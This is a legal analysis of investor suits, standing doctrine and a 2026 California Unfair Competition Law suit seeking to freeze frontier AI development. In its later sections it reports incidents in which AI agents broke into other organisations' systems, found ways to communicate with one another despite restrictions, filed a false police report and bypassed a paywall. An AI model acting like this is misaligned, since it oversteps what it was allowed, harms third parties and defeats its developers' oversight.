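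The protection excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A newly listed company has no record of public forecasts for investors to judge it by, and its managers know far more about the business than investors do. If Anthropic had predicted in its S-1 that a new safeguard would be ready by spring, it could not use the 1995 law to defend the prediction.

The exclusion probably matters less than it seems to, because judges had already developed a similar rule. The *bespeaks caution* doctrine, which also covers public offerings, holds that a forecast isn't misleading if specific warnings accompany it. That gave Anthropic's lawyers another reason to include so many warnings. Forecasts the company makes later, such as those in its 2027 earnings reports, can also qualify for the 1995 protection.

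### How many AI suits are there, and what are they about?

Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. All 15 included fraud claims under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and only one also included a Section 11 claim. Seven concerned AI development, five concerned data centers and four concerned hardware or other infrastructure, with some overlap.

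The AI suits made up 13% of the core filings but accounted for $385 billion (73%) of the $529 billion in market value that companies lost when the alleged truth came out. These losses reflect the size of the companies more than the strength of the cases, and they include declines unrelated to the alleged fraud.

The count doesn't separate safety claims from claims about capability, but complaints about exaggerated capability seem to be much more common. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who helps run the university's database of these suits, blamed the rise in 2025 on "AI washing", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The term means overstating how much AI a company has or how well it works. Suits over capability are easier to bring than suits over safety, because exaggerated capability can lead to disappointing sales that appear in a quarterly report, while an unsafe model may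 still sell well.

There is much less information about how the AI cases end. Cornerstone Research counts filings, not outcomes, and most of the 2026 suits are too recent to have outcomes. Judges usually dismiss a large share of all securities class actions, and most of the rest settle. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securities Class Action Trends* mentions a slight decline in dismissals, but across every kind of company.

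Trials are rare, though three reached verdicts in the first half of 2026. In one, a jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. The defendants won the other two.

### What the threat of a suit can change

Section 11 probably does the most good before anyone sues. Anthropic's filing listed 22 underwriters, each with a reason to check the safety claims, because a reasonable investigation was its main defense against a suit. If the company wrote that it tests whether each model can help with biological weapons, a careful bank would have asked to see the tests, and an executive who expects that request has some reason to run them.

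A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less. Under Rule 10b-5, silence alone isn't fraud, so a developer that publishes nothing about its tests is safer from investor suits than one that publishes a detailed account with a mistake in it. Customers and regulators push for more disclosure, and California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. Still, lawyers worried about securities suits will tend to prefer "we are committed to safety" to a list of tests.

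When investors win, much of the money comes from the company or its insurers, so current shareholders largely pay former ones. People hurt by a model get none of that money. If a disaster bankrupted the developer, the victims would at least be paid before the defrauded shareholders, because bankruptcy law ranks shareholders' fraud claims below those of ordinary creditors.

Unlike private investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue over a false statement without proving that anyone relied on it or lost money, so it could act before a price fall or a disaster. It might obtain penalties or an order against further false statements. But it would still have to show that the company said something false or misleading. If an AI company announced, "We skipped the biosecurity tests because a competitor was about to release a similar model", and that was the whole truth, neither the commission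 nor an investor could use these laws to stop the release.

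## Can a court act on an AI harm that has not happened?

Investors can't recover damages until the share price falls, but a court can issue an injunction before anyone gets hurt. To get an injunction from a US federal court, a plaintiff must show that the danger to her is real and fairly close, that the defendant is creating it, and that a court order would reduce it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would have trouble with all three, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that such a suit could work.

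A shareholder would normally bring a balancing claim in Delaware's courts. Those courts don't have to apply the federal test, but they have their own reasons for refusing to rule on claims that rest on guesses about the future.

### How the federal test treats risk

Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads this as requiring every plaintiff to show:

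- an injury in fact, meaning a concrete harm to her in particular that has happened or is imminent;
- causation, meaning that the harm comes from what the defendant did and not from someone else's independent choice;
- redressability, meaning that a ruling in her favor would probably prevent or reduce the harm.

The leading case on future harm is the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, from 2013. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications, because they feared the surveillance would pick up their own calls and emails. The Court held that they could not sue because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five uncertain steps. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another method, get a special court's approval, succeed in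 intercepting something, and catch the plaintiffs' side of it. Some of the plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by traveling abroad to talk in person, but this didn't allow them to sue either, because the threat they were avoiding was too speculative.

A substantial risk of harm is enough, even if the harm is not "certainly impending", though the Court has never said what percentage counts as substantial. In a footnote to the opinion that used the stricter phrase, the Court said it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk", and lawyers were unsure which test applied. SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* explains that a unanimous Court answered this a year later by joining the two phrases with "or".

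Whether a court can act on a future harm also depends on the remedy the plaintiff seeks. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm can support an injunction if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but can't by itself support damages. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to businesses could collect damages. The other 6,332 couldn't, because the false flags had stayed in the company's internal files. The Court gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him for damages if he hits her car, but not if she gets home safely.

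By the same reasoning, nobody can collect damages merely because a dangerous model release put them at risk. A plaintiff suing to stop the release has a stronger case, but must still show that the risk is substantial.

### Two stricter rulings in August 2026

In *Trump v. California* (2026), a group of states challenged an executive order that told federal agencies to compile lists of citizens and propose new postal rules for ballots. The states won an injunction, but the Supreme Court put it on hold on August 24 because the order required nothing of the states and any harm depended on what the agencies did later. Judges may not find standing by "stacking hypothetical on hypothetical". The Court also relied on *ripeness*, the rule that a court won't decide a dispute that depends on events that may never happen. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned similarly in another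 challenge to the order, but told the plaintiffs they could come back if the government did what they feared.

A week later, in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the government keep building a ballroom at the White House. The plaintiff relied on one member, an architectural historian, who said the finished building would spoil her view. The majority answered that distress at what other people do is not an injury, however expert or committed the plaintiff is. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) sides with the dissenters, who thought the majority had misapplied the Court's environmental cases.

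After the ballroom ruling, an AI safety researcher's fear of a competitor's next model does not give her standing to sue, however well she understands the danger. *TransUnion* had left open whether the emotional harm of knowing about a risk could count as an injury, and the Court now seems less likely to hold that it does.

Both August rulings were interim orders, and both protected the federal government. The Court says it is especially strict about standing when a plaintiff asks it to find that another branch of government has violated the Constitution. A suit against a private AI company doesn't raise that concern. But the defendant in TransUnion was also a private company, and the Court still required concrete harm.

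### A small cancer risk that was enough

The D.C. Circuit held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) that a very small risk was enough for standing. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A treaty banned it from 2005 except for critical uses, and the agency allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption under that exemption. The council, an environmental group, said this was too much. Its expert estimated that the exemption would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

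The court first dismissed the case in March 2006. ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) reports that the court found the feared illnesses "too speculative and hypothetical". The judges had considered each member's annual risk, which was trivial. Then the EPA's expert, who had built the model both sides used, told them that a lifetime figure made more sense. A person's lifetime chance of getting nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule was about 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's.

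NRDC had nearly half a million members. Multiplying 500,000 by those two probabilities gives 2.5 and 3.9 extra cancers, and the court inferred that two to four members would get cancer because of the rule. In August the court withdrew its first opinion and held that NRDC could sue. More pesticide means more emissions, a thinner ozone layer and more cancer, a causal chain the judges called "fairly straightforward."

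NRDC still lost, because the international agreements it relied on were not enforceable as US law. Its standing argument would also be harder to make now. In 2007, the same court, in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, required plaintiffs to show both that the defendant had substantially increased a risk and that the resulting risk was substantial. In 2009, the Supreme Court held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* that a large group cannot sue just because some unnamed member will probably be harmed. Sturkie and Logan (2011) compared four of the D.C. Circuit's risk cases from this period and found that its analysis varied with the type of case, so *NRDC* is better read as one of the court's most generous standing decisions than as a settled rule.

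### The end of the world that was not

In March 2008, Hawaii residents Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, describes their three theories of how the collider might destroy the Earth: by turning it into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter; by making a tiny black hole that would swallow it; or by creating a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that could set off a runaway reaction. CERN, the European organization that built the collider, had published a safety review that found "no basis for any concerns". Sancho and Wagner acknowledged that other scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do.

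Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit without deciding whether the plaintiffs' fear gave them standing. They had sued under a federal statute that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. She held that the collider was not a major federal action because the United States had paid $531 million toward it, less than 10% of the cost, and had no vote at CERN. The statute would have been little use to the plaintiffs anyway. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world* (2009) points out that they wanted to stop the project until someone proved it could not destroy the Earth, while the statute only prevents agencies from acting without information.

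The appeals court did rule on standing in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (9th Cir. 2010). Three judges held that Wagner needed "some credible threat of harm" and had shown only that the experiments might have bad consequences. The case would have failed even with a credible threat, because CERN ran the collider, Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, and an order against the US government would not have stopped the collider. When the court ruled in August 2010, the collider had already been smashing particles together for months.

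### What separates the two cases

| | Pesticide | Collider | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has this harm happened before? | Yes, skin cancer is common | No | No |
| How likely is it? | Both sides used one model and got similar figures | The safety review found no danger | Experts disagree enormously |
| How would it happen? | Through known chemistry and biology | Through theories that the safety review rejected | Through several possible routes, some involving models that don't exist yet |
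| Could the defendant prevent it? | Yes, by allowing less pesticide | No, CERN was in charge | Partly, because each developer controls only its own models |

The pesticide posed a tiny risk to each person, but both sides agreed on how it caused cancer and roughly how often. The collider plaintiffs feared a far worse outcome but had no accepted estimate of its probability.

AI falls somewhere between these two cases. A plaintiff's fear of AI should be more credible than Wagner's fear of the collider, because several people who run AI companies think the danger is real, while the physicists who ran the collider thought it was imaginary. But their belief doesn't give her anything comparable to the EPA's model.

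### Why the size of the disaster doesn't settle it

Suppose a plaintiff's expert testifies that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be 20,000 times the 1-in-200,000 risk in *NRDC*, and with about eight billion people alive, the expected death toll would be about 800 million. The materiality test for investor suits weighs a risk's probability together with its size, so this risk would outweigh almost anything.

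To decide standing, a judge first asks whether the plaintiff has shown a substantial risk. If the company's expert puts the chance at one in a million, the judge decides whether the plaintiff has still proved enough, rather than averaging the two figures and multiplying by eight billion. If the plaintiff hasn't, the case ends there. The D.C. Circuit has said that a graver injury can justify suing over a smaller increase in risk, but the increase still has to be real. If a judge accepted the 10% figure, and that the defendant was responsible for it, the risk would probably be large enough.

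Pooling the risk across members doesn't help either. NRDC's half a million members each faced a small, separate risk of cancer, so it was nearly certain that at least one would get it. A risk of extinction falls on everyone at once, so an organization with half a million members would have the same 10% chance of losing anyone as an organization with one.

A danger that everybody shares raises another objection, because federal courts don't hear *generalized grievances*, complaints that a plaintiff shares with the whole public. In the collider case, according to Tan, the government argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) says the brief it filed on appeal for physicists, including two Nobel laureates, made a similar point.

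The objection that no one can sue over a harm everyone shares is weak if the danger is real, because a person who dies along with everyone else has still suffered a concrete harm. The Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a harm can count even though many people share it. The objection has more force against someone who only wants a company to obey the law. In *TransUnion*, the Court imagined a statute that let every American sue any polluter for $100, and said that people the pollution had not hurt still could not sue. Someone who complains only that OpenAI neglected its mission is in the same position as those people, unlike someone who shows that a particular model will probably kill her.

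### Four proof problems for AI

A plaintiff's most basic problem is that no AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there is no base rate from which to estimate the risk. Scientists can estimate how many cancers a pesticide will cause because doctors have records of many past cancers. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' controls are evidence that control can fail, but nobody knows how often such an escape would lead to disaster, or whether the next generation of models will be safer or more dangerous.

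Experts also disagree widely. In a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A plaintiff would quote that result, but the rest gave a lower chance. A federal judge must also check that an expert has used a reliable method before admitting her opinion, and it is hard to say what a reliable method for predicting extinction would be.

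A third difficulty is the causal chain. In the pathogen example, a resident who sued after the release would have to show that:

1. someone will try to use the model to make a pathogen;
2. that person will get past the safeguards;
3. the model will provide help that she could not have found elsewhere;
4. she will succeed in making and releasing the pathogen;
5. it will reach the plaintiff.

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the chain looks uncomfortably like the one in *Clapper*, and both depend on a third party's choices.

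A claim can sometimes proceed even when the harm depends on other people's choices. In 2019, the Supreme Court let states challenge a citizenship question on the census because some households would predictably refuse to answer. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it held that doctors who objected to easier access to an abortion drug could not sue over the costs of treating other doctors' patients, because the causal link was too speculative. An unidentified attacker is harder to predict than those households or patients.

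A claim that an AI system will escape human control doesn't depend on a criminal misusing the system, so the plaintiff has fewer steps to establish. But if the claim concerns a future model, she still has to predict what the company will build, what the model will be able to do, and whether the company will notice a problem before release. A judge who follows *Trump v. California* would probably find such a claim premature.

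The last problem is that a rival might build the same thing, so an order against one company might remove only part of the danger. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), where the agency argued that regulating American cars would hardly matter while other countries' emissions grew. The Court held that slowing global warming was enough for the state to sue, even if the order could not stop it. The Court also gave Massachusetts some leeway because it was a state protecting its own territory. That leeway would help a state attorney general more than a private plaintiff.

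The Ninth Circuit was less receptive in *Juliana v. United States* (2020). Twenty-one young people sought an order requiring the federal government to plan a phase-out of fossil fuel emissions. Two of the three judges accepted that climate change was hurting some of them, but doubted that the order would do enough and held that supervising such a plan was beyond a court's power. In June 2026, the same court rejected another youth climate suit, this one over President Trump's orders promoting fossil fuels. It found the injuries too speculative to trace to the orders and again said the requested relief was beyond its power, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026).

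A plaintiff suing an AI company would cite *Massachusetts*, but the reasoning in that case fits emissions better than AI harms. Each ton of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, whoever emits it, so cutting a ton always helps a little. If a court stopped one AI developer and a competitor released an equally dangerous model a month later, the plaintiff might gain only a month. If the company that stopped was the most careful one, she could end up worse off. In the pathogen example, a competitor already sells a similar model, so the company would argue that an attacker could use that model instead.

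The plaintiff would have a better chance if the model was clearly more capable than anything else available, and if she asked for a modest order. A judge could supervise an order not to release the model until it passes specified tests much more easily than a plan to transform a country's energy supply.

### Are executives' own estimates good evidence?

Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity would be an obvious exhibit in a suit against Anthropic. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can generally use a company leader's statements against the company, even if they aren't based on a scientific method. Such a statement may help the plaintiff most early in a case, when the judge assumes that her factual allegations are true.

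Some precedent supports giving weight to a defendant's own warnings. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), a man who ate beef feared mad cow disease and challenged a federal policy that allowed the sale of meat from cattle too sick to walk. Although officials had not yet found a case of the disease in the United States, the Second Circuit let him sue, partly because the government's own studies and statements supported several of his main claims. Officials announced the country's first case the same month as the ruling.

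Baur's claim was narrower than an AI plaintiff's would be, though. The government's statements concerned the danger from the cattle he complained about, while Amodei's estimate covers all of AI, including what competitors and other countries build, over an unspecified period. The plaintiff needs to know how much one company's conduct adds to the danger. An executive can consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and that the chance would be 25% if his company closed. If a court accepted both numbers, the estimate would help the company.

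The estimate is also a personal judgment. It shows that the fear isn't eccentric, which Wagner couldn't show about the collider, but it doesn't explain how the disaster would happen. I expect a judge would find test results much more persuasive. If a company's safety team measured how often a model gave useful help with a pathogen, and found that ordinary users got past the filters in one attempt out of 20, the plaintiff would have a measured rate for part of her causal chain. Anthropic's disclosure that its models "have demonstrated" abilities relevant to biological weapons is useful for the same reason.

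Relying heavily on executives' estimates could also lead their lawyers to tell them to stop giving any, and the public would then learn less about what the people building AI expect.

### What changes in state court

Article III binds only federal courts. California's constitution has no equivalent, so its legislature can let people sue without showing the kind of injury that a federal court requires. Some California statutes, including the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), still set their own standing rules. Delaware courts often apply tests similar to the federal ones, but they do so as a matter of self-restraint, to avoid giving advice on hypothetical disputes.

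A shareholder who meets the ownership threshold has a further advantage because section 367 recognizes her right to sue. So the pension fund in the pathogen example would not have to show that the pathogen would probably reach its own staff or retirees. Anthropic could not end the case by moving it to federal court, because a federal judge who found that the fund lacked standing there would normally have to send the case back to state court.

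The fund could still sue too early. Delaware judges decide whether a dispute is ripe by weighing the plaintiff's need for a prompt answer against the value of waiting for more facts. A complaint that Anthropic might someday release something dangerous would fail. Once the board has voted to release a particular model, a judge would have an actual balancing decision to review. But if the fund learned of the release only on the day it happened, it would have to ask the court to withdraw a model that people were already using.

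To stop the release while the case continued, the fund would need a preliminary injunction. The Court of Chancery grants one only if the plaintiff shows:

- a reasonable probability of winning the case;
- a threat of imminent *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that money could not put right later;
- that she would suffer more without the order than the company would suffer under it.

Few harms are as irreparable as a pandemic. But the harm must also be imminent and more than speculative, so the fund would still have to argue about probability, even though it has avoided the federal test. Courts also mainly consider harm to the plaintiff or, in a derivative suit, to the company. The fund could argue that an attack would bankrupt the company and that its directors could never repay the loss.

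The fund might have a more promising argument that doesn't depend on the pandemic. Delaware courts sometimes find irreparable harm when stockholders have to vote without important information, because no one can say afterward what an informed vote would have been worth. The fund could argue that stockholders in a PBC are similarly entitled to a board that informs itself before balancing competing interests, and that money can't replace the decision an informed board would have made. The judge could then order the company to delay the release until the directors had read the safety team's memo, without deciding how likely an attack was. No court has accepted this argument in a PBC case, and the company would reply that the voting cases don't apply because the board, not the stockholders, makes release decisions.

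Money could be an obstacle even for a strong case. A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post security, which compensates the defendant if the order was a mistake. If a three-month delay would cost the company $1 billion in sales, the company would ask for security on that scale, and a fund with the minimum $2 million of stock might not proceed. The judge can set a lower amount. A final injunction after trial needs no such security, but the trial might come long after the release.

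### Should courts accept a weaker showing of risk?

The ordinary rule depends on the plaintiff being able to sue after the harm occurs. The woman in *TransUnion*'s example can sue the reckless driver if he hits her, assuming that she survives and he can pay. After an AI catastrophe, both assumptions might fail. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, the company could pay only $1 trillion, and if the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a suit or hear it.

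The Supreme Court accepted a related argument about timing in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026). A congressman challenged his state's practice of counting mail ballots that arrived after election day, and the Court did not require him to show that the practice would probably cost him the election. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that requiring this would delay many suits until just before the vote or after it, when a court could do little good, and would turn judges into "political prognosticators". A plaintiff suing an AI company could make a similar argument against having to prove that a disaster is likely.

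But Roberts relied on candidates having an interest in the count that ordinary voters don't share. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought everyone has the same interest in a fair election. A person worried about extinction has no interest that others don't share. The concern that judges forecast poorly also weakens that person's case. If judges are bad at predicting elections, which happen every two years, they are unlikely to be good at predicting the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

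A court could loosen the test by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, but that would let in almost any other claim along with the AI cases. Suppose Wagner had persuaded a judge that the collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people. That is eight expected deaths, roughly what NRDC's expert predicted from the pesticide. Any plaintiff could make up for a lack of evidence by imagining a larger disaster. If the court had stopped the collider on that basis, physicists would not have used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

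Multiplication would also help people who want AI to go faster, such as a cancer patient waiting for a model that speeds up drug research. A judge who heard suits from both sides would have to choose between two contested forecasts and would in effect set the country's AI policy. Gillmor thought the collider debate mattered to more people than physicists, but that Congress's purpose in passing an environmental statute was not to have a court settle it. The Supreme Court accepts that sometimes nobody can sue, and in the abortion drug case, as the Federalist Society notes, it rejected the argument that somebody must have standing.

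The objection that courts should not make policy is strong when a plaintiff wants to halt AI development in general. It is much weaker when a company's own tests show that a finished model can help make a weapon, the safeguards don't work, and no similar model is available. A court could treat that as a substantial risk without estimating the chance of extinction, and without allowing suits like Wagner's.

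## Can nonprofits use California's Unfair Competition Law to stop AI development?

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five leading AI developers from building anything more capable than the systems they already had. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets some private plaintiffs seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits don't need to own shares, and in state court they don't have to meet the federal injury test, but the UCL requires them to have lost money or property.

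The suit does not depend on what a company's charter promises, so Google and Meta, which are ordinary corporations, face the same claims as Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which are public benefit corporations (PBCs). The PBC safe harbor is not a defense because it covers only directors' duties to the company and its stockholders.

### What the nonprofits want

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Besides Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI Group, they sued the OpenAI Foundation and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

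- using AI to build better AI, known as *recursive self-improvement*;
- trying to build AGI, or a superintelligence that goes beyond it;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

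Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled by November 13. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on November 18, also mentions no response, ruling or move to federal court. This lack of activity means little, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after the plaintiffs serve the complaint.

The companies also have 30 days to try to move the case to federal court, which would be difficult. Defendants generally can't move a case on the ground that the parties come from different states if one of the defendants is based in the state where the plaintiffs sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California. The companies could argue instead that the case depends on federal law, but they would then have to show that the plaintiffs have standing, which they would much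 rather dispute.

### How the UCL borrows other laws

The UCL prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff *borrow* a violation of almost any other law and treat it as unfair competition, even if that law gives her no right to sue. In 1998, for example, the California Supreme Court let a group called Stop Youth Addiction sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although private groups could not enforce the criminal statute against such sales.

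The AI complaint borrows the law of *public nuisance*, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. Normally a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them differently from the general public. The nonprofits may avoid that rule by suing under the UCL, but they still have to prove the nuisance.

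Nuisance law is useful to the plaintiffs because it doesn't require a statute that mentions AI. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. That knowledge was essential to the case, so executives' warnings about AI may help more here than in a dispute over standing. The plaintiffs can use the warnings to show that the companies knew of the danger, whether or not the percentages are right. But the lead paint was already in children's homes, whereas most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened.

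The companies' most obvious defense is that no law forbids developing a more capable AI model. This defense is strong against the first two practices on the list, self-improving AI and AGI, because no California statute bans either. It is weaker against hacking, because California's computer-crime law prohibits knowingly accessing someone else's system without permission, and plaintiffs could try to base a claim on that law too. The companies would respond that nobody there knew an agent was breaking in. A court would then have to decide whether running an agent that has broken into systems before makes the next intrusion a knowing one.

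The nonprofits can also argue that the companies' conduct is "unfair", a term that can cover practices no other law prohibits. California courts have not settled on a test for unfairness. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, which would let the nonprofits argue about catastrophe directly. Others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted, which would help the companies.

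A plaintiff can't use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so the companies could argue that the state has chosen to let them keep building. The nonprofits have a good argument that requiring a developer to describe its safety precautions doesn't amount to approving them. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court distinguished between a law that permits something and one that merely fails to prohibit it.

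### Have the nonprofits lost money or property?

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit on the public's behalf, even if the defendant had never affected them. Some lawyers abused this by accusing thousands of small businesses, such as garages and restaurants, of minor violations and offering to settle for a few thousand dollars. California's voters responded by passing Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. Public prosecutors are exempt from this requirement, so San Francisco's city attorney could bring much the same case without having lost anything.

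To satisfy Proposition 64, an organization must show its own losses, not just its members'. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that money spent responding to a harmful practice can count. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred too many patients outside its network. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it, time they would otherwise have spent on other work. The court accepted those hours as a loss because staff time costs money.

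Under the ruling, an expense counts only if the organization incurred it "in furtherance of a bona fide, preexisting mission" and in response to a practice that threatened that mission. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it doesn't count, so the nonprofits can't rely on what they spent writing their 63-page complaint.

The groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models, according to ABC News. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable did this. The strength of this argument depends on what each group did before suing.

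| Plaintiff | Why its spending might count | How the companies might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable Education Fund | It says it moved resources from other work to AI risks | It must show what it gave up, and that its mission came before the dispute |
| Public Citizen | It has campaigned for consumers' safety since 1971 | A group with so many causes is always choosing among them, and this was one more choice |
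| Heat Initiative | It campaigns for children's safety online, so time spent on rogue agents comes out of that work | Rogue agents and pandemics don't particularly threaten that mission |
| The Alliance for Secure AI | AI risk is its main subject, so the threat to its mission is clear | Warning about AI is what its founders set it up to do, so it diverted nothing |

Public Citizen probably has the best claim if it kept good records, because it has a long-standing mission and plenty of other work it could have set aside. The Alliance may have the hardest time qualifying because it was created in 2025 to warn about AI and would have spent its money on AI issues anyway. It could answer that a particular incident forced it to drop a project it had already planned. The case can continue even if only one of the four groups qualifies.

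A plaintiff who qualifies must also connect their losses to each defendant. If Public Citizen's staff spent a month responding to OpenAI's July hack, OpenAI caused that loss, and Meta would argue that it had nothing to do with the hack.

The companies' best argument on standing is that Aetna's policy was already in force and affecting doctors, whereas the nonprofits are partly responding to disasters that may never happen. They could cite the US Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the abortion drug, which held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" after medical associations had spent money on studies and public education about the drug. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, so the companies would argue that California should follow that ruling. The nonprofits would answer that *Aetna* binds the San Francisco court, and that a federal ruling from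 2024 is not evidence of what California's voters meant in 2004. That answer is probably enough at the trial level, but the California Supreme Court could reconsider *Aetna*.

### Can small incidents support an order against large ones?

The nonprofits try to avoid the charge of speculation by starting with past incidents. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the others opens with the July hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. It then cites news reports of four smaller incidents. OpenAI's agents tried to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and gained access to an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. The complaint turns to executives' forecasts only after describing these incidents.

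The July incident is the best documented of them. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, notes that OpenAI acknowledged it, Hugging Face published its own findings, and outside researchers investigated parts of it. He also describes how the agents found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent this, which suggests that a safeguard failed in addition to a test going wrong.

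All five incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX would argue that a judge can't restrict their work because of what a competitor's agents did. The complaint's answer is that none of the companies fully understands or can reliably control its systems, but the plaintiffs would probably need evidence about each company's own models to persuade a court to restrict all five.

The UCL lets a court issue an order against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for another hack. Several incidents within a few months are good evidence that there will be more, and would readily support an order aimed at unauthorized access itself, such as one requiring better isolation during tests.

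The step from there to catastrophe is much bigger. Suppose a chemical plant has had five small leaks. They show that the plant's containment can fail, as it would have to in a deadly leak, but they don't prove that a deadly leak is coming. The AI incidents are similar evidence about a loss of control, since an agent would have to get past its developer's safeguards before it could escape and do enormous damage. They are much weaker evidence about the pathogen example, in which a person misuses a model that does exactly what she asks.

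California courts have been reluctant to treat fear of a disaster as a nuisance. In 1994, an appeals court rejected a suit by property owners who feared that jet-fuel tanks at an Orange County airport would explode. The tanks had not exploded or leaked, and the court held that fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance claim. The nonprofits can distinguish that case because AI agents have already broken into other people's systems. But the companies would reply that this makes only the break-ins a nuisance, and that extinction, like the explosion, is still only a feared future injury.

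In a related criticism, Hetzscholdt says the complaint tends to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict with certainty. That's a fair point, but the comparison also helps the nonprofits, because manufacturers need a regulator's approval before selling a new airliner or drug in the United States, while no regulator has to approve a new AI model.

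The order is also poorly suited to preventing such incidents. Models that existed before November 12 caused all five, and the order would let the companies keep using them. It would stop the companies from building models that might do more harm, but would not directly prevent another break-in like July's. The plaintiffs could reply that a judge should at least keep the problem from growing. A company would answer that a new model might be more capable and better behaved, in which case the order would keep the worse one in use.

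### Should a court leave this to legislatures?

California judges can decline to issue a UCL order if it would involve them in complicated policy decisions or require constant monitoring. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to decide whether nursing homes had enough nurses, because a state health agency was better placed to do so. Whether to halt AI development is a much larger question. The companies would also point out that in 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

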